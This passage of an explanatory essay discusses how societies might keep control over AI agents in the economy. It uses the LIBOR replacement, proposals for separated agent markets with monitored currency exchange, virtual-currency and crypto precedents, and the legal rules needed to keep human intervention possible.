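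Financial markets have also replaced a benchmark that seemed indispensable. For decades, lenders based interest rates on LIBOR, an average of what large banks estimated it would cost them to borrow from one another. Regulators wanted to end LIBOR after traders were found to have rigged it, but about $200 trillion of contracts depended on the dollar version alone. In 2017 the British regulator announced that it would stop making banks submit these estimates after 2021. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing a replacement rate in 2018. In 2022 Congress passed a law that supplied a new rate for contracts with no workable fallback, and banks stopped setting the dollar version in June 2023.

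Replacing LIBOR worked, but it took six years, a working alternative and an act of Congress. AI would probably be harder to remove. LIBOR was only a number, so nobody had to relearn a job to do without it. Everyone also switched together, whereas a firm that gave up AI on its own would lose business to firms that kept it.

In both the British and LIBOR examples, people switched to a replacement rather than doing without. If people replace one AI system with another, they still depend on AI, but they regain some say over which system they use and what its goal is. A town that can change its AI planner within a year has a slow form of control, even if nobody there could plan the food supply by hand. It would lose that control if every available planner ran on the same model, or if people had to rely on the old planner to evaluate the new one. Asimov's engineers were close to that position,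 since each generation of Machines had helped design the next.

### A separate economy for agents

Another approach is to limit the connections before people come to depend on them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes that AI agents trade with one another in markets partly separated from the human economy. The paper uses "permeability" to mean how easily trouble can cross the boundary. It predicts that a highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident if nobody acts. The shopping agents on sale by late 2026 fit this forecast, since they spend ordinary money in ordinary shops.

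Agents in a separated market might use their own currency, with people overseeing its exchange for ordinary money. For example, the operator could cap withdrawals from the market at €100,000 a day. A fault that drained €2 million an hour from clients' accounts could then do at most €100,000 of damage outside the market before staff looked at it the next morning.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that other AI systems watch the market for fraud and signs of a crash. Automated systems would freeze a suspicious account or deal immediately, and only the most difficult or important cases would go to people. This responds to Wiener's warning about speed, because people would review deals that a machine had already stopped. It would also give those machines a lot of power. If one mistakenly froze a wholesaler's account on a Friday night, shops might have no bread by Monday.

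The biggest weakness of a currency barrier is that it separates money but not goods. If agents in the market decide which lorries carry a hospital's supplies, the hospital runs short when the market stops, however little currency has crossed the boundary. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a completely sealed market would be useless. They also say that the market's insulation depends on how much of the economy runs through it, so people would have less protection as they came to rely on the market more.

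Rules separating virtual money from real money are a partial precedent, but people who want to move value across such a boundary often find a way. In 2009 China's government ruled that an online company's virtual currency could buy only that company's virtual goods, after people had begun to accept "Q coins", issued by the internet company Tencent, as payment for real goods. Most makers of online games also forbade players to sell game money for real money. Even so, a report for the World Bank's infoDev programme put the trade in game money and related services at about $3 billion in 2009.

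Cryptocurrencies show that keeping a market separate from ordinary banks can limit the damage when it collapses. TerraUSD was supposed to stay at one dollar through an automatic exchange with a second currency, Luna. In May 2022 both collapsed within about a week, destroying some $40 billion. Many savers were ruined and several crypto firms failed, but banks had few links to the market and came to little harm. The following March, a bank failure hurt a cryptocurrency. USDC fell below 90 cents because $3.3 billion of the money backing it was stuck in the failed Silicon Valley Bank.

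Trials of agents themselves have been small or simulated. Anthropic's office market capped each person's losses with a $100 budget, though nobody could step in while the agents traded. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes simulated economies in which governments and firms could test taxes, market rules and strategies before using them. A simulation is as isolated from the real economy as a market can be, but it shows only how its simulated people and agents would behave. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised real-world trials, such as sharing out water in one farming district or managing a university's electricity, which would be much better evidence.

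### What a law would have to require

Businesses have too little reason to stay ready for a shutdown. Suppose a supermarket chain has a 2% chance each year of a long failure of its automated systems, which would cost the chain €10 million and its customers and suppliers €40 million. A trained team that could take over by hand would prevent these losses and cost €500,000 a year. The team would save the chain 2% of €10 million, or €200,000 a year on average, so the chain won't pay for it. Counting everyone's losses, the team would save €1 million a year, twice what it costs.

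Some laws already address parts of this problem. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Since January 2025, EU banks have also had to test their emergency plans every year and plan how they would leave any technology supplier that supports a critical service. Grid operators in North America must regularly test the power stations they would use to restart the grid after a blackout. The EU's AI Act contains a rule that people must be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems, for instance with a stop button, but the rule doesn't cover most pricing or stock-ordering programs. A stop button also doesn't restore lost skills or provide an alternative to the system being stopped.

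To protect the ability to intervene as well as the right, a law for automated markets would need to require at least the following:

- Every agent has a registered owner whom a court can reach. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law might go as far as banning deals with unregistered agents.
- Large or irreversible actions wait long enough for a person to review them, except where waiting would itself do harm, as on a power grid.
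- Operators of essential services regularly run part of the service without the program, using the staff who would have to take over.
- Customers can move their data to a second supplier that doesn't depend on the same model.
- A named public authority can freeze a market, and has to answer quickly to anyone whom the freeze harms.

Deciding who pays for the damage would be harder. Tomašev and colleagues propose treating a coordinated group of agents as one legal body, much like a company. This could work for a team of agents that one firm runs. It is less clear how the proposal would apply to two bakeries' pricing programs that never communicated, because a court would first have to decide that they were a group.

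The limits would also have to apply to nearly everyone. Tomašev and colleagues stress that no single firm or government controls how permeable the agent economy is. If one exchange makes agents wait an hour and another lets them trade immediately, many of their owners will choose the faster one. A large country could still refuse to connect its banks and power grid to markets without such limits, much as JPMorgan Chase keeps outside agents from logging in as its customers.
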